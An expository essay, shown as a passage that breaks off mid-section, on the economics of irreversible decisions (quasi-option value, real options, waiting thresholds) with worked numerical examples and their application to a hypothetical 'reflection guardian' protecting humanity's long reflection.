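# Irreversible decisions under uncertainty: quasi-option value, real options and how cautious a reflection guardian should be

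## Irreversible decisions and the idea of a reflection guardian

The economics of irreversible decisions studies choices in which one option permanently rules out the others and the person choosing expects to know more later. Its central result is that waiting can have a value of its own, so a project that looks worthwhile on today's estimates may still be worth delaying. Economists worked this out in the 1970s for forests and wild land, and then again, largely separately, for factories and mines. More recently, a few philosophers have proposed that humanity should delay its irreversible choices until it has a better idea of what is worth wanting, which raises the economists' problem on a far larger scale.

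The economist Claude Henry (1974) examined one of the first cases in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, a planned ring highway around Paris, where the choice was between preserving public forests and destroying them. Suppose the planners do not know what those forests will be worth to Parisians in twenty years. A common practice is to weight each possible value by its probability, add up the results, and treat the average as a known price. The planners then build the road if its benefits exceed its costs, including the average value of the lost forest.

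But only one of the two options can be reversed. Planners who leave the trees standing can still build the road if they later learn that few people care about the trees, though they will have lost some years of easier traffic. If they fell the trees and then learn that people care a great deal, they can't act on that information. An average leaves out whether planners could still act on what they learned. Henry proved that replacing uncertain quantities with their averages leads to irreversible decisions more often than is best, even for a risk-neutral decision maker, meaning one who has no dislike of risk as such. Henry called this the irreversibility effect. In its general form, it is the claim that expecting more information later should make one commit less to an irreversible action now.

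### What the terms mean

An irreversible action is one whose effects nobody can undo, as when hunters kill the last members of a species. A partly irreversible action is one that people can undo at a cost, as when a firm sells its steel works for less than it paid. Fully irreversible actions are rarer than the models suggest. Robert Pindyck's *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (1990) describes most business investment as "largely irreversible", because the firm cannot disinvest and get its money back. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a manual on cost-benefit analysis, gives the example of farmers who clear a primary forest. A secondary forest may one day grow there and look much like the old one, but its ecology will be different. Formal work mostly ignores such gradations. Treich's *Décision séquentielle et Principe de Précaution* (2000) notes that the standard two-period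 model makes the cost of turning back either zero or infinite.

Every loss is irreversible in some sense because time runs one way, as Sunstein (2008) points out in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*. If Jones plays tennis this afternoon instead of working, the afternoon is gone. If an oil project in Alaska starts five years late, the oil is unavailable for those five years, and they can't be recovered either. Sunstein thinks that people who stress irreversibility mean one of two things. The first is that it is worth giving something up now to keep options open until more is known. The second is that some losses, such as the extinction of a species, differ in kind from the goods one would weigh against them. The second idea may well be right, but it does not settle how much caution to take. The economics below concerns the first.

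The ordinary method of judging a project uses three more terms. Discounting means counting later amounts for less than present ones. At 10 percent a year, 110 euros next year count as 100 today. Expected net present value is the probability-weighted sum of an action's future benefits minus its costs, after discounting. An even chance of gaining 300 euros or losing 100 euros today has an expected net present value of 100 euros. The value of information is what one gains by learning something before choosing instead of after. For example, a weather forecast has this value for a walker only while they can still go back for an umbrella.

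Treich has a small example in which the ordinary method goes wrong. A public authority can build a dam for 500. The dam brings in 200 at once and then, with equal probability, either a further 1,000 in the next period or nothing. The discount rate between the periods is 10 percent. Building now has an expected net present value of

−500 + 200 + (½ × 1,000) / 1.1 ≈ 155,

which is positive, so the usual rule favours building. Now suppose the authority can wait one period, see which case has come about, and build only in the good one. The plan is then worth

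½ × (1,000 − 500) / 1.1 ≈ 227.

Waiting is better by about 73, although the dam itself is no better than before. Most of the gain comes from the bad case, in which the authority keeps its 500, a saving worth 250 on average. Paying later in the good case saves about another 23. Together, these savings exceed the 200 of first-period income that the authority gives up by waiting.

This result depends on two conditions. If the authority could get its 500 back, it would build at once and pull out on bad news. If no new information were coming, waiting would be worthless, since a dam built in the second period would only break even on average. Irreversibility and uncertainty together give a reason to delay, but the strength of that reason depends on the figures. If the dam had earned 300 at the start instead of 200, building at once would have been worth about 255, and the authority would have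 been wrong to wait.

It is also not always obvious which option is irreversible. In the Paris case, only the felling was. With climate change, the OECD chapter notes that both acting and waiting can be irreversible, because governments cannot recover the money they sink into cutting emissions, and the warming that builds up while they wait may be permanent.

### Two literatures on one problem

The habit that Henry criticised was common among economists. Arrow and Fisher (1974) opened *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* with the economist Allen Kneese's complaint that studies of pollution damage had treated matters of chance as certain. In *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, Fisher (1997) conceded that generations of cost-benefit analysts, himself included, had simply replaced uncertain benefits with their expected values.

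Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered a tract of land that its owners could either preserve or permanently develop. They found that preservation had an extra value that the ordinary calculation missed. This value is the gain from being able to use later information if one does not take the irreversible action now. They called it quasi-option value because other economists already used "option value" for a different quantity, which depends on people's aversion to risk and can be negative. Quasi-option value does not depend on risk aversion, and it is never negative because a decision maker can always ignore new information.

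Henry reached the same idea independently in the same year and followed it up in a second article, *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets* (1974). The road example reflected his interest in real decisions. Linnemer (2026), in *Man of Merit*, a study of Henry's career published after his death in 2025, reports that through the 1970s Henry, unusually, both wrote theory for the leading journals and made detailed case studies of environmental decisions. In the early 1980s he gave up theory to concentrate on case studies and policy advice. Henry and Henry (2003), in *L'essence du principe de précaution*, summarized the core of the theory by saying that after an irreversible disturbance, nobody can make a correction or use any further information that arrives.

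Economists studying business investment reached much the same conclusion. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, wanted to explain why investment rises and falls with the business cycle. He argued that a firm should make an irreversible investment only when the cost of deferring it exceeds the expected value of the information gained by waiting. Others drew on the theory of financial options. A call option gives its holder the right, but not the obligation, to buy a share at a fixed price before a certain date. A firm that could build a factory is in a similar position, because it can choose whether and when to pay a fixed cost for an asset of uncertain value. Economists call this a real option. Investing uses up the option, so a firm that invests gives up the chance to wait as well as the money.

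According to Traeger's *What's the Option?* (2013), the two lines of work had little to do with each other until 1994, when Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's book *Investment under Uncertainty* brought real options to a wide audience. Dixit and Pindyck measured the value of waiting as the value of a choice that one can postpone, minus its value if one had to make it now or never. *The Odd Notion of "Reversible Investment"* takes from their book the result that when a firm can choose its timing under uncertainty, the ordinary net present value rule is right only if the firm can also reverse the investment.

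The value of waiting differs from quasi-option value. Fisher had concluded that the two models were formally equivalent, which would have allowed environmental economists to use the much larger stock of results from finance. Mensink and Requate showed in 2005 that the two differ, and Traeger later set out the general relation between them. In Treich's dam example, the quasi-option value is 227, because the plan of an authority that waited and expected to learn nothing would be worth zero. The value of waiting is only 73, because an authority that had to decide now or never would build the dam and gain 155. The correct comparisons are 227 with 155 and 73 with zero, and both support waiting. An authority that compares 73 with 155 will build too early.

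### The long reflection and its guardian

The Oxford philosopher William MacAskill proposed a long reflection in interviews in 2018, and *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) collects the early statements of the idea. MacAskill suggests that humanity first reduce its risk of extinction to almost nothing. It would then work out what is actually valuable before settling the stars or committing civilisation to any one direction. His reason is that people have been confidently wrong before. Aristotle was brilliant and morally serious but still defended slavery, and MacAskill thinks people today probably hold views just as bad without noticing. A pause of ten thousand years would use up almost none of a future lasting billions of years.

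Estimates of how long the reflection should last vary widely. The EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *Long reflection* lists figures from "centuries (or more)", given by the philosopher Toby Ord in *The Precipice* (2020), to MacAskill's "perhaps… a million years". MacAskill spoke of "moral option value" and of gaining moral information. His reasoning resembles that of the planners outside Paris, but they were waiting to learn the value of a forest, while he wants to wait until people know what is valuable in general. It is much less certain that centuries of philosophy would supply that knowledge than that a planner could learn whether a dam will be profitable.

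Both philosophers would let ordinary life continue. Ord asks only for enough confidence in the broad shape of the goal before each bold step that could fix a large part of the future. Small steps could go ahead, and so could steps that people are already sure are good. Someone would have to enforce this restraint, however. A commenter on MichaelA's collection asked how anyone could prevent people from taking bold steps on their own. The commenter could think only of a totalitarian world government, but assumed nobody intended that. MichaelA replied that no one had a detailed answer.

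A reflection guardian is a hypothetical authority that would protect a long reflection by blocking irreversible actions. Arrow, Fisher, Henry, Dixit and Pindyck had landowners, planners and firms in mind, so applying their results to a guardian of all humanity needs its own defence. Existing law falls far short of a power to block irreversible actions. For example, Sunstein notes that the US National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to discuss the irreversible commitments of resources that a project would involve.

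A reflection guardian would clearly block the launch of a self-replicating probe to another galaxy if the probe were fast enough to eventually pass beyond the reach of anything sent after it. MacAskill's own example is a society that tells its AI systems to work out what is right and then do it. He called this reckless, despite his sympathy for the view that moral questions have true answers.

Most cases would be less clear, because a guardian often could not tell beforehand what people would be able to undo. Harm can appear long after its cause. Farmers in Europe and North America began feeding antibiotics to livestock on a large scale in the 1950s because the animals grew faster. Henry and Henry recount that a British commission recommended a ban on three of the drugs in 1968, for fear of resistant bacteria, and that European ministers banned four only in 1998. Farmers could have stopped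 the feeding at any time, but nobody in 1950 could have known whether stopping would also make a drug effective again once bacteria had become resistant to it. Reversal may also depend on technology that does not exist yet; according to the OECD chapter, scientists may one day recreate extinct species. It may also depend on politics: a constitution has a procedure for amendment, but its drafters cannot know whether later generations will ever have the votes to use it.

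A guardian would therefore seldom be able to label an action simply reversible or irreversible. It would have to estimate the probability, *p*, that nobody could undo the action. For almost any action of consequence, *p* is above zero and below one. The guardian would forbid nearly everything if it blocked every action with *p* above zero, and nearly nothing if it blocked only those with *p* equal to one. So it has to choose a threshold in between, which sets how sure it must be that people could undo an action before it allows them to take it.

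## Calculating what delay is worth in a two-period choice

Before a guardian can set a threshold for *p*, it needs to know what delay is worth when *p* is one, meaning the action is certain to be irreversible. Arrow and Fisher studied this case as a choice over two periods. A public authority owns a tract of wild land. In the first period, it either develops the land permanently or preserves it and faces the same choice again in the second. Between the two periods, the authority learns what the preserved land is worth.

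Fisher and Krutilla (1983), in *The Economic Theory of Nature Preservation*, give an example of such news. Botanists had found a wild grass related to corn in a remote, mountainous part of Mexico that was due for development. The grass is perennial, so crossing it with corn might have produced a crop that farmers didn't have to replant every year. Seed and preparing the ground cost about $150 a hectare in the United States, which had about 28 million hectares of corn, so a successful hybrid might have saved American farmers around $4 billion a year. Nobody could have included that figure in a cost-benefit study of the site before the discovery.

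Suppose that development yields 15 in the first period and 40 in the second. Preservation yields nothing in the first period. In the second it yields 100 with probability 0.4, if the site turns out to be valuable, and 10 with probability 0.6, if it turns out to be ordinary. The second-period figures already include discounting, and the authority simply wants the highest expected value. It has four plans to consider:

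| Plan | If the site is valuable (0.4) | If the site is ordinary (0.6) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Develop now | 55 | 55 | 55 |
| Preserve in both periods | 100 | 10 | 46 |
| Preserve now, develop later in any case | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Preserve now, decide after learning | 100 | 40 | 64 |

An authority that expects to learn nothing can't carry out the last plan, because it will never know which case it is in. Its best choice is to develop now, which yields 55. If it expects to learn the site's value, it should preserve the site for now, which yields an expected payoff of 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 40 = 64. The payoffs and probabilities are the same in both situations, so the best choice changes only because the authority expects to learn.

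If the authority waits instead of developing now, it gives up 15 for certain but gains a 0.4 chance of ending up with 100 instead of 40, which is worth 24 on average. It should therefore wait as long as development would bring in less than 24 in the first period. If it had no prospect of news, it should wait only if development would bring in less than 6.

### The two theorems of 1974

The general argument needs some notation, which Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, set out in a convenient form. Write B₁(0) for the first-period benefit of preserving and B₁(1) for that of developing. Second-period benefits are B₂(0, θ) for a preserved site and B₂(1, θ) for a developed one, where θ stands for whatever the authority doesn't yet know. E means the average over the possible values of θ, weighted by their probabilities. Then the value of developing now is

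V(1) = B₁(1) + E[B₂(1, θ)].

The value of preserving now and learning nothing is

V*(0) = B₁(0) + max{E[B₂(0, θ)], E[B₂(1, θ)]},

and the value of preserving now and then learning θ is

V̂(0) = B₁(0) + E[max{B₂(0, θ), B₂(1, θ)}].

The last two expressions differ only in whether averaging comes before or after choosing. An authority that learns nothing averages each option's value over all cases and then picks one option, whereas an authority that learns θ picks the better option in each case and the results are then averaged. Choosing case by case can never do worse than making one choice for all cases, so V̂(0) is at least as large as V*(0). This is an instance of Jensen's inequality. The prospect of information can therefore raise the value of preserving, but it doesn't change the value of developing now, V(1), because an authority that has developed the site can't act on what it learns.

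Arrow and Fisher proved that preservation carries this extra value, V̂(0) − V*(0), and concluded that an efficient policy will generally restrict development somewhat. Henry's theorem about averages follows from the same gap. An analyst who treats the preserved site as worth 46 for certain values development correctly but undervalues preservation, so the only possible mistake is to develop a site that should have been preserved.

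Every figure above is a plain expected value, so neither theorem requires risk aversion. Fisher and Hanemann note that both also hold for a risk-averse authority if one measures benefits in utility instead of money.

The theorems also rely on other assumptions. Fisher and Hanemann take benefits to be proportional to the area developed, so the best plan is always to develop all of the site or none. The conclusion can fail if developing only part of the site may be best. They also assume that the news arrives whether or not the authority builds. This is reasonable when the news concerns a plant's medicinal value, which researchers discover by studying the plant, not by clearing its habitat. It is less reasonable when the authority can learn only by developing part of the site.

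The theorems also don't imply that the authority should always wait. If development brought in 30 in the first period instead of 15, the authority should build at once, because building would be worth 70 and waiting 64. Arrow and Fisher explicitly held that irreversibility lowers the benefits of an action, and that one should then weigh those benefits against the costs in the usual way.

### Quasi-option value and the value of waiting

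The quasi-option value of the site is V̂(0) − V*(0), or 64 − 46 = 18. All of it comes from the case in which the site is ordinary. An authority that preserved the site and learned nothing would go on preserving it, because 46 is more than 40. If the authority learns that the site is ordinary, it can develop and get 40 instead of 10. This happens with probability 0.6, so the expected gain is 0.6 × 30 = 18. The chance of finding the site to be worth little is therefore a reason to preserve it today, because preserving is less risky when the authority can change its mind.

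Quasi-option value was originally a correction for planners who ignore future information. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value: Some Misconceptions Dispelled*, describe it as a shadow tax on development. A planner who compares 55 with 46 will build. A planner who first subtracts a tax of 18 from the value of development compares 37 with 46, and makes the right decision without thinking about learning.

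The value of waiting is the gain over having to decide now or never. An authority facing that choice would develop and get 55, so the value is 64 − 55 = 9.

The two measures differ by the cost of postponement, which is what the authority would lose by holding off if no news were coming. It would get 46 instead of 55, a loss of 9. So:

value of waiting = quasi-option value − cost of postponement = 18 − 9 = 9.

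(The last two nines are equal only because of the figures chosen. If development brought in 20 in the first period, the quasi-option value would still be 18, but the cost of postponement would be 14 and the value of waiting only 4.)

This is enough to settle the dispute over whether the two concepts are equivalent. Fisher based his case for equivalence on a subtraction. In his version, the value of waiting is

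max{V(1), V̂(0)} − max{V(1), V*(0)}.

He cancelled the terms that the two halves share and was left with V̂(0) − V*(0), the quasi-option value. But this step works only if preserving is the better choice in both halves. For the site above, the expression is max{55, 64} − max{55, 46}, or 64 − 55 = 9, while the cancellation would give 18. *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent* (Mensink and Requate, 2003) pointed out the flaws in the proof and split the value of waiting into quasi-option value and a "pure postponement value", the negative of the cost of postponement. According to *Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* (2015), Fisher conceded in 2005 that the two concepts are equal only in special cases.

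Fisher's claim is correct in one kind of case, however. Aslaksen and Synnestvedt (2004), in *Are the Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Henry-Hanemann Option Values Equivalent?*, found that he had tacitly assumed an authority that would hold off even if it expected no news. Mensink and Requate had considered only an authority that would build. Changing the probability that the site is valuable, and nothing else, produces both situations:

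| Probability that the site is valuable | Develop now | Preserve now, learn nothing | Preserve now, then learn | Quasi-option value | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55 | 40 | 52 | 12 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 55 | 46 | 64 | 18 | 9 |
| 0.6 | 55 | 64 | 76 | 12 | 12 |

At 0.6 the authority would preserve the site with or without news, so it loses nothing by postponing, and the two measures agree. At 0.4 it would build if it expected no news, so the measures differ. At 0.2 it should build even though news is coming, because building is worth 55 and waiting is worth 52. The value of waiting is then zero rather than −3, because the authority doesn't have to use its right to wait.

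Quasi-option value is 12 at probabilities of both 0.2 and 0.6, but the authority should build at 0.2 and wait at 0.6. So quasi-option value can't settle the decision on its own. The economist A. Myrick Freeman argued in 1984 that quasi-option value could be negative. Fisher and Hanemann replied in a 1985 note that he had confused it with the net benefit of preserving, V̂(0) − V(1). At a probability of 0.2, the net benefit is −3, while quasi-option value is 12.

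The gap between the measures also appears in an example that Dixit and Pindyck made well known. A firm can pay 1,600 for a factory that makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for 200 this year. From next year the price will be permanently either 300 or 100, with equal probability. At an interest rate of 10 percent, building now is worth 600. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth about 773, and building next year regardless is worth about 545. *Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* puts the value of waiting at 173 and quasi-option value at 227. The difference of about 55 is what the firm would lose by building a year late without learning anything.

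The same paper recommends that analysts drop quasi-option value because it doesn't depend on what the project would earn right away. That is a fair objection to using it as a decision rule. Traeger also considers the value of waiting the more straightforward rule, but thinks quasi-option value helps show how much of the case for delay comes from learning. Quasi-option value can also guide research spending. An authority that has already decided to leave a site alone for now, and wants to know how much to spend on studying it, should use the 18, not the 9.

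### What the news itself is worth

Decision theorists used the value of information long before 1974, and some economists thought quasi-option value was the same concept under another name. Hanemann's *Information and the concept of option value* (1989) showed that the two are distinct but that one bounds the other.

Suppose someone promises an undecided authority that it will learn the site's true value before the second period. The authority would then preserve the site and expect 64, instead of building and getting 55, so the promise is worth 9. This is the value of information in the whole problem. Quasi-option value is the value of the same information on the condition that the authority preserves the site in the first period. An authority committed to doing so would get only 46 without the information, compared with 64 with it, so the quasi-option value is 18.

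Fisher and Hanemann showed that quasi-option value is always at least as large as the value of information in the whole problem. News adds less for an authority still free to build now, because it has a better alternative if no news comes. At a probability of 0.2 in the table above, the news is worth nothing to an authority with a free choice, which would build anyway, but 12 to one that has ruled out building in the first period. At 0.6 it is worth 12 to both.

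Fisher and Hanemann also suggested estimating quasi-option value by survey. One could ask a planner how much they would pay for information about the future benefits of a site, assuming they do not develop it now. Without that assumption, the planner would be giving the value of information in the whole problem, which may be much lower.

*Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* calls the bound an error and points to projects that lose money now but should do well later. Suppose development costs 10 in the first period and yields 50 in the second, with preservation as before. Building now is worth 40, preserving throughout is worth 46, and building in the second period regardless is worth 50. Preserving and then learning is worth 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 50 = 70. Quasi-option value is 70 − 50 = 20 and the value of waiting is 70 − 46 = 24, so the value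 of waiting is larger here.

But this doesn't refute Hanemann. The paper equates the value of information with the value of waiting, which compares waiting with a now-or-never decision. In Hanemann's problem, an authority that expects no news can still build in the second period and get 50, so the news is worth 20 to it and the bound holds exactly. The authority gains the other 4 by being able to build late instead of never, whether or not it learns anything. Traeger calls this the simple option value. When it is positive, one has to add it to quasi-option value before comparing the total with the net present value of building now.

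So far the authority has learned the truth for certain, which real research rarely achieves. Go back to the original figures and suppose instead that the authority commissions a survey of the site which gives the right answer four times in five, whichever kind of site it is. The authority will preserve the site if the survey reports that it is valuable and develop it otherwise. Three things can happen:

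- The site is valuable and the survey says so (probability 0.32), which yields 100.
- The site is ordinary but the survey says that it is valuable (0.12), which yields 10.
- The survey says that the site is ordinary (0.56), and the authority develops it for 40.

The plan is worth 32 + 1.2 + 22.4 = 55.6. Quasi-option value falls from 18 to 9.6, and the value of waiting falls from 9 to 0.6. If the survey is right only seven times in ten, waiting is worth 51.4 and the authority should build now, although quasi-option value is still 5.4. *Quasi-Option Value* (Graham-Tomasi, 1993) gives the general result that a more informative source of news is never worth less to a decision maker than a less informative one. The case for delay can weaken quickly when the news is only fairly reliable, because the cost of postponement stays the same however poor the survey is.

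### Estimates for real decisions

Fisher and Hanemann returned to the perennial corn to show how one might apply the theory. Their partly hypothetical calculation treats the discovery as still uncertain, although botanists had already made it. They assumed that preserving the Mexican site had a 25 percent chance of bringing any benefit, with a maximum of $6.82 billion, and that development had a 90 percent chance, with a maximum of $7 billion. On these assumptions, the expected future benefit was $0.763 billion for preservation and $3.111 billion for development, and quasi-option value was $0.328 billion.

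Development looks better than preservation by more than $2 billion in the second period, so a planner who held off and learned nothing would develop then. That gap is therefore not a reason to build now, since developing at once adds only the first-period benefits. The planner should build now only if those benefits exceed the first-period benefits of preservation by more than $0.328 billion. A planner who ignored the prospect of news would build if they exceeded them by any amount.

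Estimates from actual cases are scarce. The OECD chapter on the subject describes a study by Bulte and colleagues (2002), which found that uncertainty about the value of Costa Rica's forests justifies more conservation, but matters much less than getting the ordinary valuation right, for example by counting the forests' benefits to the rest of the world. A study of Clear Lake in Iowa by Corrigan and colleagues (2008) suggests that waiting can be worth a lot. They measured how much compensation people would require to commit to cleaner water at once instead of waiting a year to learn more about what it was worth to them. This amounted to more than 75 percent of what people would pay for the improvement on average. The Iowa figure deserves less weight than its size suggests, because it comes from only 158 respondents, who were answering survey questions rather than giving up money. Neither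 study is much of a guide to the size of quasi-option value elsewhere, which depends on what people stand to learn.

These sources don't all define quasi-option value the same way. The OECD chapter defines it as the expected value of waiting minus the value of the better immediate commitment, either developing or preserving forever. The site in the example has a quasi-option value of 9 by that definition and 18 by Arrow, Fisher and Hanemann's.

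### The older option value

The terminology can also confuse because "option value" has an older meaning that depends on risk aversion. Graham-Tomasi recounts that the economist Burton Weisbrod introduced it in 1964. Suppose a woman has an even chance of wanting to visit a certain park next year, and that a visit would be worth 20 euros to her. Her expected benefit from the park is 10 euros. If she would pay up to 12 euros today to make sure the park stays open, the extra 2 euros are option value in Weisbrod's sense, similar to the premium people pay for insurance.

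This example doesn't depend on learning, and no one postpones a decision. Mäler (2002), in *Environment, Uncertainty, and Option Values*, relates the sign of the premium to how the benefits vary with people's incomes and preferences. A park works as insurance if people value it most when they are poor, but not if they enjoy it mainly when they are rich. Many economists, including Fisher, dropped the "quasi" as Arrow and Fisher's concept gained favour over Weisbrod's, so a paper with "option value" in its title may be about either concept.

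### Two common mistakes

One mistake is to count quasi-option value twice. An analyst who considers every plan for the site, including deciding after learning, will value preservation at 64, which already includes the quasi-option value of 18. Adding 18 again gives 82, and the authority would then reject a development worth 70 today, even though 70 is more than it could expect from waiting. Adding 18 is correct only if the analyst left out learning and arrived at 46. Freeman was right on this point, and Fisher and Hanemann agreed with him that quasi-option value results from a well-constructed analysis and should not be estimated separately and added to it. The OECD chapter warns against a common version of the mistake, which is to list quasi-option value as a component of the total economic value of a forest or wetland, alongside its timber or fish.

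The other mistake is to claim quasi-option value when no useful information will arrive. As with Treich's dam, irreversibility and uncertainty then give no reason to wait, and the authority in the example would lose 9 by holding off. There is also no reason to wait for news that couldn't change the decision. Suppose preservation yielded at most 35 instead of 100. The authority would then develop the site in the second period whatever it learned, so it would gain nothing by learning. Delay may still make sense for another reason, such as falling construction costs, but the argument for it must then be based on that reason.

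A reflection guardian could easily make this second mistake by reasoning that an action is irreversible and its value uncertain, so people should hold off until they know more. To claim quasi-option value for the delay, the guardian would have to say what people might learn in the meantime and which findings would lead it to allow the action. If it couldn't name any such finding, it would be in the same position as the authority choosing between 46 and 55, and it would need a different argument for the ban.

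## Setting the point at which to stop waiting

In the previous section, all the news arrived between two periods, so the authority waited once and then chose. Most real news arrives gradually, and some never stops arriving, so the decision maker needs an action threshold, which is the level of expected benefit, relative to cost, at which it becomes best to stop waiting and act.

The widget factory provides a simple example. Pindyck's version in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* has every sum at half the size of the one described earlier, with the same even odds and 10 percent interest. The factory costs 800, and a widget sells for 100 this year and then for either 150 or 50 forever. The expected income from building now is worth 1,100 today, so building now is worth 300. If the firm waits a year and builds only if the price has risen, its plan is worth

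½ × (1,650 − 800) / 1.1 ≈ 386.

The flexibility to wait is therefore worth 86.

Suppose the factory's cost falls. Each reduction of 1 adds 1 to the value of building now but only about 0.45 to the value of waiting, because a firm that waits pays only half the time, and a year later. The two plans are equally good at a cost of about 642, and below that the firm should build at once. Under the ordinary net present value rule, the firm would build at any cost up to 1,100, so the two rules disagree when the cost is between about 642 and 1,100. At a cost of 642, the expected income is worth about 1.7 times what the firm pays.

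The chance of a price rise also has a threshold. With the cost back at 800, the firm should build now only if that chance is above 88 percent. Under the ordinary rule, it would build at any chance above 20 percent.

Pindyck checked the 386 by a second method, from finance. Suppose the firm keeps its right to build and also sells 8.5 widgets short, meaning that it borrows them, sells them at today's price and must buy them back later. If the price rises to 150, the right to build is worth 850 and the widgets cost 1,275 to buy back. If the price falls to 50, the right is worthless and the widgets cost 425. The combination is worth minus 425 either way, so it carries no risk and must earn the ordinary interest rate. After accounting for the 85 the firm pays to borrow the widgets for a year, the right to build must be worth 386 today. A firm that builds now gives up that right, so the full cost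 of building is 800 + 386 = 1,186, which is more than the 1,100 it would get.

This also shows that the firm isn't waiting out of fear. It could insure itself against a fall in the price by selling widgets in advance on a futures market. Building now would then be safe but still worth only 300, and waiting would still be better.

### Waiting with no deadline

The widget firm needs to wait only a year because the price never changes after that. McDonald and Siegel (1982), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, dropped that assumption. In one of their examples, a government is considering building a canal through Everglades National Park. It can delay indefinitely, but once it builds, it can't restore the park's ecology. The canal's value keeps changing, and the government has to decide how high that value should be before it builds.

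McDonald and Siegel assume that a project's value follows a random path called geometric Brownian motion. At each moment the value moves up or down by a small random percentage, and earlier moves don't help predict the next one. The volatility, *s*, measures the size of these moves. If *s* is 0.2, the value ends the year within roughly 20 percent of where it started in about two-thirds of years. The value may also have a steady trend, *a*. The decision maker always knows what the project is worth today but not what it will be worth next year.

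Because the opportunity never expires and the path has no memory, the problem looks the same every day except for the project's current value, *V*. The best plan is therefore to pick one threshold, *C*, and act when the value first reaches it. On that day the decision maker gains *C* − *F*, where *F* is the cost. The day may be a long way off, or it may never come. McDonald and Siegel use a standard result for paths of this kind: the promise of one dollar on the day the value first reaches *C* is worth (*V*/*C*)^*e* today. Here *e* is not the base of natural logarithms but the root above 1 of

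*r* = ½ *s*² *e*(*e* − 1) + *a* *e*,

where *r* is the discount rate. The whole plan is worth

(*C* − *F*) × (*V*/*C*)^*e*.

A higher threshold brings a larger gain, but later and with less certainty. The two effects balance when *C* = *e*(*C* − *F*), which gives the rule:

act when the benefit reaches *F* × *e* / (*e* − 1).

The table shows the result for a volatility of 0.2 and no trend. The last column gives the chance that a project worth exactly its cost today will ever become valuable enough to go ahead. With no trend, this chance is one divided by the multiple.

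| Discount rate | *e* | Benefit needed, as a multiple of cost | Chance of ever acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 2 | 2 | 50% |
| 1% | 1.37 | 3.7 | 27% |
| 0.1% | 1.05 | 22 | 5% |

At a discount rate of 4 percent and a volatility, *s*, of 0.2, the decision maker should wait until the benefit is twice the cost. McDonald and Siegel give this multiple as a rule of thumb for any project without a trend whose variance, *s*², equals the discount rate. They call the underlying figures "surprisingly reasonable" and note that 0.2 is about the volatility of the stock market. With the same volatility and a discount rate of 1 percent, the multiple is about 3.7, and it grows without limit as the rate approaches zero. This is awkward for a very patient guardian, because someone who loses nothing by postponing a gain always has a reason to hold out for a larger one.

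The last column shows that a high threshold delays some projects and permanently prevents others. Half of the projects that are just worth their cost today will never be worth twice their cost, so a decision maker who waits for that threshold will never carry them out. With a threshold of 22 times cost, 19 out of 20 are never carried out.

### How much the exact threshold matters

A firm loses little if it sets its investment threshold moderately too low or too high. Suppose a project costs 100 and is worth 100 today, and the discount rate is 4 percent. The firm gains nothing by investing at once. If it waits until the project is worth 200, which is the best threshold, its plan is worth 25. If it invests at 150 or 300 instead, the plan is still worth about 22, roughly a ninth less. Larger errors lose more. The plan is worth only about 8 with a threshold of 110 and 9 with a threshold of 1,000.

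So a decision maker can do fairly well without precise figures, as long as it avoids both extremes. This helps because the inputs are hard to estimate, and the multiple depends heavily on the trend in the project's value. If the value tends to fall by 5 percent a year, the multiple drops from 2 to about 1.3. If it tends to grow by 2 percent a year, the multiple rises to 3.4. Part of that rise comes from growth alone. Even if the value were certain to grow by 2 percent a year, the firm should wait until the project was worth twice its cost, because it could delay paying while the value grew. If the value tends to grow as fast as the discount rate, the decision maker should never stop waiting.

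McDonald and Siegel also let the cost vary. In the Everglades, the cost includes lost recreation, and nobody knows how much future visitors will value the park. The decision then depends on the ratio of benefit to cost and on how much that ratio varies. If the benefit and the cost tend to rise and fall together, the ratio varies less, so there is less reason to wait than if they moved independently.

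A fixed deadline also changes the rule. On the last day, the firm has no option left to preserve, so it should invest if the benefit exceeds the cost by any amount. The threshold falls to that level as the deadline approaches. McDonald and Siegel could not find a formula for this case, which has to be solved numerically.

### When the opportunity may vanish

Many opportunities have no fixed deadline but could disappear at any time. A firm that delays a new product may find that someone else has launched a better one. McDonald and Siegel represent this as a constant hazard rate, a fixed chance per year that the project's value drops to zero, independent of its other changes in value. They show that accounting for this risk means adding the hazard rate to the discount rate.

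The risk that a payment never arrives lowers its value today much as a higher discount rate does. At a discount rate of 4 percent, 100 dollars due in a year is worth about 96 dollars today. An 8 percent chance that it never arrives lowers that to about 88 dollars, roughly its value at a discount rate of 12 percent with no risk of loss. Adding a hazard of 8 percent a year to the 4 percent case therefore gives the threshold for 12 percent. The root *e* rises from 2 to 3, and the multiple falls from 2 to 1.5.

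A hazard makes the most difference to people who would otherwise be patient. The same 8 percent hazard reduces the multiple from 3.7 to 1.6 for someone with a discount rate of 1 percent. Someone who doesn't discount at all, but faces a 1 percent chance each year of losing the opportunity, should act once the value reaches 3.7 times the cost instead of waiting forever. Rivals who may invest first also create a hazard. *Preemption Games* (Anderson, Friedman and Oprea, 2008) found that laboratory investors stopped waiting at much lower values when they had competitors.

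All of these figures hold the project's present value fixed, which is reasonable when the event would end only the chance to act. But if a war would destroy the factory as well as the opportunity to build it, the risk of war also lowers the factory's present value. One has to account for that reduction first, and it may put the project further below its threshold even as the threshold falls.

### Why only bad news is a reason to wait

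More uncertainty can raise the threshold, but Bernanke showed that only the possibility of bad news gives an investor a reason to wait. Under his investment rule, the investor compares the cost of delay with the gain from waiting, which is the probability that the next period's news will show the commitment to be a mistake, multiplied by the expected size of the mistake.

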